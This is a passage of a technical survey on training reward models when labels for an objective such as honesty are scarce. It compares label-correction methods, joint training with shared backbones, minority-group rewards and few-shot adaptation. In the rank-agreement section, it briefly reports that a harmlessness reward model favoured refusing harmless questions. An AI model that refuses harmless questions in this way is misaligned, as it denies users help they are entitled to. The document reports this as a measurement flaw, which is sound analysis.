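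The table gives win rates, which are comparable only within a row. The rates for summaries and dialogue are from the lower sampling temperature.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closes most of the gap in every row. But Xia and colleagues did not test DPO on the good 20% alone, which is the comparison a team with few labels needs most. With 40% of the labels flipped, the machine labels match human labels 60% of the time, well below the 75% at which the plain correction starts to help. By that threshold, DPO on the good labels alone might have done as well as DDPO or better, and DDPO may have beaten training on mixed labels only because mixing them was harmful.

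Random flips are also the wrong kind of error for testing a method that removes systematic bias. In the weak-judge row, which is more relevant, DDPO recovered about 60% of the gap, compared with 77% to 92% in the other rows. The supply of good labels was also generous, at about 5,000, a fifth of the pairs built from 25,000 film reviews. The relabelled pairs in the main tests were a random subset of the full set, so every density ratio was 1 and those tests provide no evidence about the weighting.

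The second method, DIPO, does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's, then corrects that estimate. Its guarantee depends mainly on the product of the errors in the judge and the density ratio, so a small error in one limits the effect of the other. In the experiments, DIPO beat the same training on mixed labels. On summaries, however, an older offline variant without the correction had a slightly higher win rate than DIPO (73.1% against 71.7%).

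### DeDPO and the human-only baseline

Pham and colleagues did compare their method with human labels alone, though for image-generation models. They took 5,000 pairs of images with human preferences, kept the human labels on a quarter of them, and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model label the rest. The model's labels matched the human ones about 80% of the time. The scores below are from PickScore, an automatic predictor of which image people prefer.

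| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected labels did about as well as four times as many human labels. Over 15 test runs with different random seeds, the score had a standard deviation below 0.01, so the gain over human labels alone is probably real. A second dataset is less informative because the smaller model scored no higher with 5,000 human labels than with 1,250, which leaves little room for any correction to improve the score.

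Two further results are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. When Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of them flipped at random, the corrected model scored 21.72, slightly below human labels alone. Yet it scored 21.90 with labels from CLIP, an older model that matched people on only about half of the pairs, even though labels at chance accuracy should add almost nothing. Some of DeDPO's gain may therefore come from something other than the content of the labels. For instance, uninformative labels pull every prediction towards 50%, which could keep a model from overfitting 1,250 pairs.

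Adding machine labels eventually stopped helping. With about 1,200 human labels, the corrected score barely changed, from 21.91 to 21.89, when the number of machine labels rose from 3,000 to 98,000. Ordinary DPO on the mixture peaked at 8,000 machine labels and then declined.

The same algebra applies to text, because it only requires a yes-or-no label for each pair. The size of the gain may differ, because it depends on how accurately the judge labels the objective. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time about which picture they like may agree with them more or less often about tact or honesty.

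### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

For language, *ABC-Align* (2026) gives a better comparison with human labels alone. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues trained the scoring head of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork preference data, with human labels on 5% of the pairs (about 3,900) and labels from a weaker reward model on the rest. They also tested PP-SSL, from *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025), which applies the correction to every gradient and tunes the correction's weight during training. The last four columns give accuracy on new pairs.

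| Labeller | Agreement with people | Human only | Mixed | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained head | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

PP-SSL gains most from the best labeller, but even then it beats plain mixing by only a point. With the untrained labeller, PP-SSL gains nothing, while plain mixing loses 11 points. The correction makes only a small improvement for a team with a good labeller and thousands of human labels. It matters much more when the labeller is poor or its quality is unknown.

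ABC-Align gives up unbiasedness. Frankel and colleagues show that any correction of this kind that stays unbiased has a floor on its variance, which more machine labels cannot lower. Their method lets part of the machine's bias through whenever removing it would add more noise than it is worth. If $B$ is the bias and $S/n$ is the floor, the share of the bias to remove is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

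In the earlier example, with 200 labels and 80% agreement, the floor is 0.0008, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.8 points. It is worth removing 93% of a 10-point bias, half of a 2.8-point bias, and 11% of a 1-point bias.

ABC-Align had the highest accuracy with every labeller, but some of its gains are puzzling. It did better with the 74% labeller than with the 82% one, and it gained five points with an untrained head, which again suggests that the machine labels work partly by limiting overfitting. In a separate test with 10% of the machine labels flipped at random, a fixed weighted average of the human and machine labels scored about 69%, against 68% for the adaptive method. The fixed average put about 20% of the weight on the human labels and needed no correction term, so a team could try it first.

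ABC-Align tolerates a small average bias in the judge, which is riskier for an under-represented objective than the average suggests. A judge that confuses honesty with helpfulness may still have a small average bias, because pairs in which the two conflict are rare.

### How to draw the human sample

The correction works even when the judge is biased, provided the human sample is not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists random sampling and good human labels as the correction's two requirements. If hurried annotators favour a confident tone as much as the judge does, their labels will agree with the judge's, and the correction will leave the bias in place.

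Active querying breaks the first requirement. A rule that selects near-ties (see "Choosing which comparisons to label") collects pairs on which the judge errs unusually often. If the judge overstates confident answers by 15 points on those pairs and by 3 points overall, the correction overshoots by 12 points. Dividing each pair's contribution by its probability of selection fixes this if every pair had some chance of being selected. Most acquisition rules take the pair with the highest score, so the others have no chance. A team that wants both active querying and a valid correction can select pairs at random with a probability that rises with the score but never reaches zero, or set aside part of the budget for a random sample.

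The judge must also be independent of the human labels. A reward model trained on the 200 pairs ("Reward models that label their own training data") might match 99% of those labels and only 75% of new ones. The team would then measure an error of 1% instead of 25% and correct almost nothing. Pham and colleagues therefore prefer a pretrained judge. They say the alternative, training the labeller on half of the human labels and correcting it with the other half, hurts both steps when labels are scarce. Revising a judge's criterion until it fits the 200 labels also makes the measured error too low, but to a lesser degree.

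### Rare kinds of response

A correction can get the average right and still leave a rare kind of response wrong. Suppose 2% of pairs contain an honest "I don't know" that people always prefer and the judge always rejects, and the judge is right about every other pair. The judge then understates the share of all pairs won by the honest answer by 2 percentage points. Adding 2 points corrects the average, but on the rare pairs the judge still gives the honest answer a win rate of 0% when it should be 100%.

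The corrected loss is better in principle, because it changes the targets of particular pairs, and with enough human labels a reward model would learn the rare kind too. With 200, the result depends on how many rare pairs the human sample happens to contain. The 20,000 machine-labelled pairs include about 400 of the rare kind, all labelled wrongly. The human sample contains four on average, and each moves the weight of 100 pairs from the wrong label to the right one, so it takes four to correct them all. With two, the right and wrong labels have equal weight, and with one or none the model learns the wrong preference. The sample contains two or fewer 24% of the time. It contains five or more 37% of the time, and then the wrong labels have a negative total weight and the loss again has no minimum.

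Sampling the rare kind more heavily makes this far less likely. If 50 of the 200 human labels go to the 400 rare pairs, each label represents only eight pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluation, and one version of its correction allows the judge's accuracy to differ between groups of outputs. Both approaches require the team to know which kinds to look for.

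### Sending hard pairs to people

A team can also have machines label the easy pairs and people the hard ones, instead of correcting the machine's labels afterwards. *VA-Judger* (2026), which introduces a reward model for video with sound, relied on Gemini's judgments in the first stage of training. It then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 hard pairs, in which the two clips were of similar quality, and Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of them. People therefore labelled all 9,146 hard pairs.

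This is good evidence that a strong recent model can label close pairs poorly. The pilot did not test whether routing beats spreading the same human labels at random. The next step also undid part of the benefit. Training required written reasons, so Gemini wrote them, and the team kept only those that led to the human verdict and passed further checks. That left 4,436 examples, and the discarded pairs probably included many on which Gemini's judgment was furthest from people's.

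Human labels can also guide the machine before it labels a pair. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues gave their language-model annotators up to eight labelled pairs from a trusted set as examples for each new pair. Pairs used as examples can't also be used to measure the annotators' errors.

Routing and correction work well together. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of the easy pairs, which are four fifths of the pool, and on 60% of the hard ones. With a random sample, the plain correction makes 200 human labels as informative as about 410. If 83 of the labels go to hard pairs instead of the expected 40, and the team weights the two groups by their share of the pool, the 200 labels are as informative as about 520. Sending all 200 to the hard pairs would leave the judge's errors on the easy pairs unmeasured, and if those errors all favoured confident answers, they would add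 a bias of 4 points.

The results depend heavily on how the team decides which pairs are hard. The easiest signal to use is the judge's confidence, but a judge that mistakes helpfulness for honesty can be confidently wrong on pairs where the two conflict. Those pairs would look easy and get machine labels, so some of the human labels have to go to pairs that seem easy.

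## Joint training with better-supplied objectives

A team with 300 honesty labels may also have 500,000 for helpfulness. Joint training puts both objectives into one model, so that the honesty reward can use what the model learned from the helpfulness labels. Those labels do not record which response is more honest, but a model that predicts them well has learned a lot about responses in general, such as whether they answer the question or contradict themselves. Joint training works when the two objectives depend on similar features. Otherwise, it can cause *negative transfer*, where data from one objective makes the reward for another less accurate.

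### What the shared part learns

A reward model can give each objective its own head on a shared backbone, as in HelpSteer2. The score for objective $k$ is then $w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y)$, where $f_\theta(x,y)$ are the backbone's features and $w_k$ are the head's weights. Labels for each objective train both the backbone $\theta$ and that objective's head. With 500,000 helpfulness labels and 300 honesty labels, the helpfulness labels determine almost everything about $\theta$, and the honesty labels are needed only to fit a small head.

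Even that head has 4,096 weights in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, far too many to estimate individually from 300 labels. Sharing helps because training on plentiful data tends to concentrate differences in quality in a few directions of the feature space. If ten of those directions also capture most of the differences in honesty, the problem in effect reduces to estimating ten weights from the 300 labels.

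### SMORM: a general head beside attribute heads

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine a large set of ordinary preference pairs with a smaller set of responses that have a rating for each of several attributes. Their model, SMORM, has one head for general preference, with weights $w_S$, and a group of heads for the attributes, with weights $W_M$. It minimises

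$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_\theta(x,y_w)-f_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\,\big\lVert W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-a\big\rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the list of attribute ratings. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second is squared error. The two datasets can contain different prompts and responses, since only the backbone connects them.

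Each term is an average over its own dataset, so 20,000 rated responses have the same formal weight as 400,000 pairs. But the terms are in different units, so the real balance between the datasets depends on the rating scale. A pair whose two responses get equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss, while a response whose five predicted ratings are each off by one point contributes 5.

The table gives RewardBench scores for Mistral-7B. In each case, Zhang and colleagues averaged the attribute heads into a single score and used it to choose between two responses.

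| General pairs and attribute data | Attribute heads trained | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | Alone | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | Jointly | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| 400,000 and UltraFeedback | Alone | 95.5 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 400,000 and UltraFeedback | Jointly | 97.8 | 61.0 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

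A gain of 13.9 points without any new attribute ratings is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model measures each attribute better. RewardBench tests which response is better overall, and the score averages all the heads. If the coherence head had become a copy of the general head, the average could still have risen.

Some results suggest that the heads moved towards general preference. HelpSteer2 has no safety rating, yet the Safety score rose by 29 points, more than any other category. With the smaller Gemma 2B, joint training on 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 raised the attribute average from 55.8 to 65.4, close to the 64.2 that an ordinary reward model reached with the 40,000 pairs alone. On Chat Hard, where general preference data is often misleading, joint training with the larger datasets lowered the attribute score by 4.1 points.

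The general head also improved, with its average rising from 64.2 to 71.0 for Gemma 2B, so the backbone apparently learned something from ratings of separate attributes that it had not learned from the general pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Their model scored 79.9 before they added a small network, trained on the general pairs, that sets the weight of each attribute. The network raised the score by combining the attributes in a way that better predicts overall preference, so the gain doesn't show how accurate any one attribute is.

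HelpSteer2 is also a generous example of a scarce dataset, and a team with 300 labels could see a much smaller gain or none.

### What SMORM's theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average attribute score $r_m$ has a lower limit that rises with the general score $r_s$:

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the sum of the attribute scores correlates positively with general preference. In practice, this sum must on average be at least as high for the preferred response in a general pair as for the rejected one. Suppose the average score differences (preferred minus rejected) for five attribute heads are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5. They total 1.2, so the assumption holds even though the fifth head favours the rejected response on average. If the fifth head measures honesty, the theorem does not protect honesty from this conflict with general preference.

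The guarantee is also weak for the average itself. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the attribute average is at least 0.5 for a response with a general score of 3 and at least 0 for one with a general score of 2, so the second response could still have the higher average. Because the proof assumes bounded features, a large enough $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the inequality, so the result is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

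Another theorem states that joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head as the datasets grow. It assumes that a single set of backbone parameters is correct for both kinds of label, which rules out negative transfer.

### Combining separate models

A team could avoid sharing by training the attribute model separately and averaging its score with the general reward model's. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2B, using prompts from a different source than the training data. In best-of-N sampling, the combination chose worse responses than the general model alone, because the attribute model was weak. If the general model correctly scores one response 0.5 points above another, and the attribute model wrongly scores it 0.8 points below, the average ranks the worse response higher. SMORM chose better responses than both the combination and the general model alone.

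Under reinforcement learning, the separate models used together outperformed two rival methods, so the problem does not arise in every setting. However, the "gold" model that judged all these responses had learned general preference, so it would have given little or no credit for gains on a particular attribute.

### How other tasks' data dilutes a scarce one

The clearest experiment on unequal shares of training data is in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to judge generated images, generated videos, answers to questions about images, and answers to questions about videos. The model writes its verdicts as text, so the four tasks need no separate heads and share every parameter. For the experiment, the researchers held the data on generated videos at 10,000 examples while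 increasing the data for the other three tasks, then added more examples of generated videos.

| Generated-video examples | Examples for each other task | Share for generated video | Accuracy on generated video | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 25% | 71.5 | 62.1 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 14% | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 18% | 72.0 | 66.4 |
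| 30,000 | 30,000 | 25% | 72.9 | 66.9 |

Tripling the other three tasks' data improved all of them but lowered accuracy on the generated-video task by 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling is important, but they did not test it. Accuracy recovered when they added new video examples, which changed both the amount of video data and its share of the training set. A team with a scarce objective needs to see the third row rerun with each of the 10,000 video examples repeated three times.

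The table suggests that the amount of data matters more than its share. Accuracy was slightly higher with 20,000 examples and an 18% share than with 10,000 examples and a 25% share. However, the smallest share in the table was 10%, far above the 0.06% for 300 honesty labels among 500,000 for helpfulness.

Sharing still helped despite the dilution. The most diluted joint model scored 69.8 with 10,000 examples, while a model trained only on generated videos scored 69.4 with about 67,000 on what appears to be the same test.

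Wang and colleagues tested whether longer training alone explained the benefit by giving single-task models as many training steps as the joint model. Accuracy at judging answers about images rose only from 47.4 to 49.0, compared with 66.1 for the joint model. But the extra steps repeated old examples, so this control doesn't separate the effect of the tasks being related from the effect of seeing more distinct data.

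### Minority groups as a stand-in for scarce objectives

Most experiments with very small shares concern groups of users rather than objectives. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) compare two ways to learn a reward for a minority. The earlier MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward for each group. SharedRep-RLHF inserts a shared layer that reduces the backbone's features to $K$ "traits", and each group has its own weights on those traits. Both methods then train a policy to maximise the worst-off group's reward.

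In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. The table gives the policy's average score by the minority's standard. "True reward" is the score of a policy trained with that standard instead of a learned reward.

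| Task | Minority share | Separate rewards | Shared layer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the shared layer closed 40% to 45% of the gap to the true reward on both tasks. In mathematics, separate rewards did better once the minority's share reached 15%. This would be expected if sharing reduces noise when labels are few but adds bias that matters once there are more. However, separate rewards scored much lower at a 5% share than at 1%, so the results probably vary between training runs by far more than the reported error margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

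Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a harder case with 10,000 dialogue prompts, where the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority gave harmlessness 70% of the weight. With a 1% minority share, or about 100 pairs, the minority's score rose from −0.038 to 0.017. The error margins were at least 0.024, so this rise could be due to chance. The majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

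Their bound on the error in each group's reward is too strong. It shrinks with the size of the whole dataset and does not depend on how many labels the group itself supplied, so it would guarantee an accurate reward even for a group that supplied none, although nothing would then determine that group's weights. The proof goes wrong where it replaces each group's error on its own pairs with its error on everyone's pairs. Sharing can reduce the number of weights that a minority's labels must determine, but the minority still needs enough labels to determine them.

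### What a pooled reward learns about a minority

The minority fares worst when the model has a single head and no information about whose judgment it is predicting. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that once one group's share of the data passes a threshold, a pooled reward ranks everything exactly as that group does. With $n$ possible responses, the threshold is

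$$\frac{n-1}{n+m}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of responses that the dominant group ranks between any two on which the groups disagree. If $n = 100$ and $m = 50$, a 67% share is enough. If the groups disagree even about neighbours in the ranking, so that $m = 0$, the threshold is 99%.

They also prove that a pooled reward still learns a preference that every group holds strongly, such as avoiding danger. In simulated control tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but gave too much reward to the speed the majority preferred. For honesty and helpfulness, the equivalent is a reward that ranks pairs correctly when the two objectives agree and incorrectly when they conflict.

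*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on two datasets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, three minority types each make up 5% of users. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranks correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
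|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Pooled, with a learned profile of each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with minority pairs given more weight | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Profile model trained further on minority pairs only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, the pooled reward model mispredicted the minority's preferences more than two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the user's identity as an input raised accuracy on the minority by 38 points. Giving the minority's preference pairs more weight raised it by another 3 points but lowered accuracy on the majority by 2.

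PAFO aims to keep both groups' accuracy in one model. It first trains a specialist for each group, starting from the model trained on everyone. It then trains a final model to match, for each pair, the probability given by the specialist for that user's group, while also using the ordinary preference loss. For the minority, the final model is about 5 points more accurate than the profile model but 8 to 12 points less accurate than the minority specialists.

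A team has less reason to accept that loss for an objective than for a user group. Zhao and colleagues need a single model because a deployed system usually doesn't know which group a user belongs to. A developer who wants an honesty score knows which objective it is for and can use the honesty specialist. Its poor accuracy on helpfulness doesn't matter if another model or head supplies that score. The specialist also shows that a team can borrow from plentiful data without training on both objectives at once ("Adapting an existing reward model from a few labels").

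Groups resemble objectives in that each has its own standard and competes with the others for shared parameters. But people who disagree about style usually agree about most of what makes an answer good, and Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately gave their groups a common trait. Honesty and helpfulness may overlap less than two groups' overall judgments do. The group experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens at very small shares of the training data, but weaker evidence about how much a scarce objective would gain from joint training.

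### Reweighting, balanced sampling and separate heads

In the earlier example of 5,000 honesty pairs and 495,000 helpfulness pairs, multiplying the loss on each honesty pair by 99 gives the two objectives equal influence. So does drawing half of every batch from each dataset. Both methods have the same expected gradient up to a constant factor, but reweighting makes the gradient much noisier from batch to batch. A random batch of 100 pairs contains one honesty pair on average, and 37% of batches contain none, whereas balanced sampling puts 50 in every batch. When a reweighted batch contains only one honesty pair, that pair has as much influence as the other 99 together.

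However, balanced sampling shows the model each honesty pair 99 times in one pass through the helpfulness data, so the model may memorise the honesty pairs. With 300 honesty pairs and 500,000 helpfulness pairs, it would see each honesty pair about 1,700 times. Using only part of the helpfulness data avoids this, but loses some of the benefit the team hoped to get from that data.

When honesty has a separate head, helpfulness labels never adjust that head, so they can't outweigh the honesty labels there, and the two heads can rank a conflict pair in opposite orders. The objectives still compete in the shared backbone, so reweighting and balanced sampling still matter. If the team freezes the backbone, the total loss splits into an independent problem for each head, and the best honesty head is the same whatever weight the honesty labels have.

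Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same priorities, since telling the model whose standard applied helped far more than reweighting did. It makes sense to give the scarce objective its own head before adjusting its share of the data. None of these studies compares all three remedies on objectives with very unequal amounts of data.

### When sharing should fail

A separate head can use only what the backbone represents. If a shared layer represents only helpfulness, the honesty head can multiply that trait by a positive or negative number but cannot add anything to it. It would still get the conflict pairs wrong, however much weight the team gave to the honesty labels.

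Real backbones have thousands of features, but the same problem can occur when a distinction has no effect on the plentiful labels. If helpfulness annotators neither like nor dislike a caveat about an old population figure, their labels do not train the backbone to represent it clearly. Long training on helpfulness could even weaken features learned in pre-training. Annotators' indifference to caveats may therefore do more harm than consistent dislike, because dislike would require the backbone to represent caveats, and the honesty head could then reverse the sign.

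Sharing also becomes less useful when the two objectives apply to different kinds of material. When Wang and colleagues trained their model only to judge answers about images, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 61.5% on answers about videos, but only from 50.2% to 52.5% on generated videos. Even the larger gain may have come partly from learning to state a verdict in the required form, because the untrained model scored below chance on some tests.

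### Checking rank agreement before sharing

A cheap way to see how two objectives relate is to measure *rank agreement*, the share of response pairs that two rewards put in the same order. Unrelated rewards agree on 50% of pairs. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured it for reward models on responses from a language model that they had not optimised for any of the objectives:

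| Objectives | Dataset | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails | 26% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 36% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness to the source | Reddit posts | 44% |

Lee and colleagues used these figures to explain how far a policy can trade one objective against another ("Testing the new reward and using it alongside others" covers interference during policy training). The figures can also help a team decide what to share. At 26%, a single head for both objectives would be badly wrong about at least one of them, and a head for harmlessness would probably violate the positive correlation that SMORM's theorem requires.

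A team with a scarce objective has no reliable second reward model to compare, but it can score its 300 labelled honesty pairs with an existing helpfulness reward model and count how often the more honest response gets the higher score. If the rate is around 75%, the standard error is 2.5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from none.

Random label noise pulls measured agreement towards 50%, so if 20% of labels are flipped, a true agreement of 95% is measured as 77%. The team can correct for this if it knows how often annotators contradict each other.

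Flaws in a reward model can also distort the figure. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF favoured refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Such refusals score low on helpfulness, which makes the objectives look more opposed than they are. BeaverTails' own labels for the two objectives agree on 46% of pairs, compared with 26% for the reward models, although the two percentages were measured on different responses.

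Agreement between honesty and helpfulness scores doesn't establish whether sharing features will help. If agreement is high, the honesty head could score well just by copying helpfulness. Sharing may still help when agreement is low, because agreement compares only the final scores, and a separate head can use the same features differently.

A more direct test is to fit the honesty head twice, once on features from the helpfulness reward model and once on features from the language model it was trained from. If the helpfulness features give better accuracy on held-out honesty pairs, including pairs where the two objectives conflict, then helpfulness training produces features that are useful for judging honesty. If they raise accuracy on pairs where the objectives agree but lower it on pairs where they conflict, the head is partly predicting which response is more helpful instead of which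 is more honest.

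## Adapting an existing reward model from a few labels

A team can benefit from 500,000 helpfulness labels without training on them again. It can take a finished reward model, keep most of it fixed, and let a few honesty labels determine the rest. Unlike joint training, this leaves the shared features mostly as they are, but it is cheap enough to repeat for every new objective. (A reward model that follows written principles adapts without any labels, if it reads the principle as people would.)

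The new labels can be used to set the weights of a mixture of existing rewards, make small updates to a model with well-chosen initial parameters, or train small matrices added to a frozen network.

### Mixing learned rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, treat each person's reward as a weighted sum of $B$ shared rewards, called the *basis*:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{i,b} \ge 0, \quad \sum_b w_{i,b} = 1$$

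Each basis reward $R_b$ is a linear function of the 4,096 features that an existing Skywork reward model computes. Training on many users fits the basis and every user's weights together. When a new user arrives with $n$ labelled pairs, the basis stays frozen and only the weights change:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log\sigma\big(w^\top \Delta_j\big)$$

Here $\Delta_j$ lists the $B$ score differences between the winner and the loser of pair $j$. Bose and colleagues choose $B$, from 2 to 50, based on accuracy on held-out data. The basis rewards are the directions that best explain the training users' choices, and they have no names or definitions.

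To use this for honesty, a team would learn the basis from the objectives that have plenty of labels, with one set of weights for each objective. It would then fit a new set of weights to the honesty labels.

### Five rewards and 20 labels

Suppose the basis has five rewards and the team has 20 pairs labelled for honesty. In one pair, the honest response scores 2 points higher on the first reward, 1 higher on the second, 1 lower on the third, the same on the fourth and 3 lower on the fifth. With equal weights, the weighted gap is −0.2, which gives the honest response a 45% chance of being preferred. If fitting to the 20 labels changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the gap becomes 0.7 and the chance rises to 67%.

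Because the weights sum to one, only four numbers have to be estimated from the labels. By a standard approximation, estimating $k$ numbers from $n$ labels adds about $k/2n$ to the average loss on new pairs. That is 0.1 here, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. The approximation is rough for so few labels, but it shows how much the basis reduces the number of labels needed. By the same formula, an unrestricted head with 4,096 weights would need about 20,000 labels to keep the added loss at 0.1.

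The saving depends on honesty being a mixture of the five rewards. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs, the responses differ only in a caveat. Annotators prefer the response with the caveat 95% of the time, but none of the five rewards responds to caveats. Every mixture then gives both responses the same score and predicts 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A model that recognised caveats would have a loss of 0.20 on these pairs. The difference of 0.49, on a fifth of the pairs, adds about 0.1 to the average loss however many labels the team collects:

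| Labels | Extra loss from estimating the weights | Extra loss from the missing caveat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

Using a hundred times as many labels only halves the extra loss, and accuracy on the caveat pairs stays at 50%. Honesty lies outside the *span* of the basis, which is the set of rewards that weighted sums of its elements can produce.

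LoRe's weights can't be negative, which narrows the range further. If all five basis rewards score the confident answer higher on the caveat pairs, every mixture does too, and accuracy on those pairs falls to 5%. A team can check for this before fitting anything by counting how many of its 20 honest responses score lower on every basis reward. Allowing negative weights would let the model reverse a reward, but that would reverse it on all the other pairs too.

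### Learning a starting point

Even a handful of weights can overfit when a user supplies only four labels. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore learns starting weights $w_0$ from which a small adjustment is enough. It uses *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. Each training user is one task:

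1. Split the user's labelled pairs into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Starting from $w_0$, take one gradient step on the support set: $w_i = w_0 - \alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{support}}(w_0)$.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights $w_i$ on the query set.
4. Change $w_0$ and the base rewards so that the query losses would have been lower.

The fourth step differentiates through the second, so training favours a $w_0$ that works well *after* adjustment, even if another would work better unadjusted. MRM also multiplies each user's query loss $L_i$ by $\sigma((L_i-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss and $\gamma$ is 0.5. This gives more influence to users whose preferences are hard to learn. Adapting to a new user requires only the second step, applied to all of that user's labels.

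MRM uses two base rewards, so its ranking of responses for a user depends only on the relative sizes of two weights. Adding more base rewards did not noticeably improve accuracy. This may mean the users differ in few ways, or that a few labels aren't enough to detect other differences.

### Results for new users

Both teams tested their methods on PRISM, a set of conversations rated by people from 75 countries, and on summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues also simulated users. The table gives accuracy on new users' pairs. The pooled reward is a single model for everyone.

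| Data | Labels per new user | Tested by | Pooled reward | LoRe | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 9 | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% | – |
| PRISM | About 4 | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM | A few | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

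LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM became a one-point loss when Cai and colleagues reran it, and its gain on Reddit summaries fell from six points to less than one. Neither paper explains the difference. The result for simulated users is weak evidence, because each simulated user's preference was a weighted sum of ten reward models, so a small basis was bound to fit.

MRM improves on the pooled reward by about one point. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher because they use a newer Skywork model for MRM than for most of the methods it is compared with. The learned starting point seems to matter, because when Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights from a few labels without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the unpersonalised pooled reward.

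Cai and colleagues report that every method's accuracy rises steadily with more labels. In their results, MRM is the most accurate throughout, and LoRe improves noticeably only once it has more labels.

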